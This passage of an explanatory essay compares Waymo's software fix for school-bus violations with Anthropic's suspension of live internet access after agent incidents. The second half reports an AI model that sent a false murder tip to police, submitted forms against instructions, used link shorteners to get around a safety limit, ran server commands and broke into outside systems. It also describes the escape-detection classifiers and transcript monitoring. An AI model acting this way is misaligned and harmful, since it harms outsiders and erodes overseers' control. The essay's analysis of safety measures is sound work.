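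NHTSA's later statement is less favourable to Waymo. On 9 November 2026 the agency announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction. This is hard to reconcile with the district's figures up to January, which show most of the violations happening before the installation was finished. Either many more followed in the next few weeks, or the agency counts a different set of incidents.

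Waymo says that it has received no citations since March 2026. Police do not cite every violation. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 citations, while the district had documented about 19 incidents. Even so, the period without citations is stronger evidence of an improvement than the drop in the table. At the rate in the last row, the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November would have brought about 13 violations and eight citations, so luck is unlikely to explain why Waymo received no citations. The improvement may have come from a later update, better remote assistance or a change in where the cars drive. The counts cannot separate these causes because no comparable group of cars kept the old software.

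NHTSA is using its query to find out why the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, is also still looking for the cause. It opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one violation after the update involved a human error. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered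 "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the car waited, and a fifth followed the car past the bus.

By Chow's rule, the system was right to ask, since a wrong guess could have hurt a child. But the car had already stopped as a precaution, and the answer led it to move. Staying put without an answer would have been safer.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children instead of keeping it waiting for perhaps a minute. A system could therefore accept one person's "Yes" but require a second opinion before acting on a "No". If assistants gave a wrong "No" in 1% of cases, and their errors were independent, two assistants would both make that mistake in only 0.01% of cases. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people who look at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake.

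### How an update differs from a rule

Waymo's correction resembles a new entry in the shared rule database of Shperberg and colleagues because one diagnosis served the whole fleet. But nobody had to discover the rule. The law already prohibited passing a school bus while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, and the cars often obeyed it at first.

In the highway simulator, the program received the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, so it could check each rule's condition without error. On a street, a car has to recognise flashing lights and a stop arm with its sensors, in any weather and on buses of many designs. A correct rule can still fail to prevent violations if the car misjudges whether the rule's condition is true. The question to the remote assistant and the plan to collect light patterns suggest that recognition was part of the problem, although the NTSB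 has not yet determined the cause.

An engineering update also lacks the formal guarantee of a written rule, which a program can check against the recorded mistake before training resumes. A software release may change how the car perceives buses, how long it waits and when it asks for help. Engineers can test the new software on recorded encounters, but the next bus will differ from all of them in some detail. An update can, however, improve the car's judgement where a simple rule would make it wait needlessly.

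### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes failures by AI agents working on websites. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real sites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

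On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a form to send the Philadelphia police a tip from a supposed witness who had seen "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe a suspect. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

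According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the safety rules in the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The rules therefore missed the tip, a false negative that one more rule would have covered.

But that line might not have been enough. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another evaluation in which the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times anyway, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. A shield that intercepts the submission would not depend on the model to apply an instruction correctly.

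Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Until the discovery, nobody could write a rule against the mistake, and the process that caused it could have done so again. Anthropic then ended that process and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

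The volume of records makes such mistakes hard to find. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of agent runs for break-ins into other organisations' systems. That search found three incidents but missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by that scan. The review found no further incident as serious as the four. Anthropic published these results 19 days before it discovered the police tip. A search for break-ins may well miss a harmful form submission, because it looks like ordinary use of a website.

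### The suspension of live internet access

Anthropic widened its restrictions in stages. On 23 July, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of the first break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more precise safeguard that the company added later. A classifier blocks an action when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, after finding the new cases, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

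A broad ban, such as removing internet access so that the agent can't reach any website, makes sense against agents that look for a way around narrow rules. Anthropic attributes most of the reported actions to what it calls persistence. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, explains that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. For example, it used link shorteners to get around a limit that was itself a safety measure against malicious text. Each narrow rule blocks one route and leaves the agent free to find another, like the Road Runner agent that found a corner its Blocker did not recognise.

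The ban protects outsiders only if it cuts the connection. In the four earlier break-ins, the evaluations were supposed to run offline, and the models' instructions said so, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

The ban mostly blocks harmless activity. The review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts confirmed four serious incidents. Many of those transcripts may only have mentioned a web address, but even if one in 100 involved real internet access, there were about 23,000 such runs for each serious incident. The ban is worthwhile only if the rare incidents do great harm or the tests it prevents matter little.

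The lost tests may matter a good deal. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. An offline copy of a website can't reproduce everything on the real one, and it can fail. One research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. Offline tests can still reveal many dangers, as the replicated incidents in ROGUE-AI showed, but they cover only hazards that somebody has built into them. If Anthropic misses a fault because it no longer tests on live sites, the fault may first appear when a customer's agent uses one, and the ban would have delayed the harm rather than prevented it.

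It is too early to say whether Anthropic chose better than Waymo, and these two cases could not settle it. Waymo's critics can point to violations that a ban would have prevented, but nobody knows how many incidents Anthropic's ban has prevented, because no comparable evaluations continued with live access. The cases show that a precise fix can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because both drew attention after something went wrong and operators whose first fix worked rarely make the news.

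Anthropic intends to keep the ban until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Its new detectors blocked every reported case in a test, but the company knew those cases beforehand. To show with 95% confidence that the detectors miss fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, they would have to catch about 300 new and varied ones without a miss. While live access is off, such actions no longer occur on real websites, so Anthropic will have to stage them offline or first restore access to a few closely watched evaluations.
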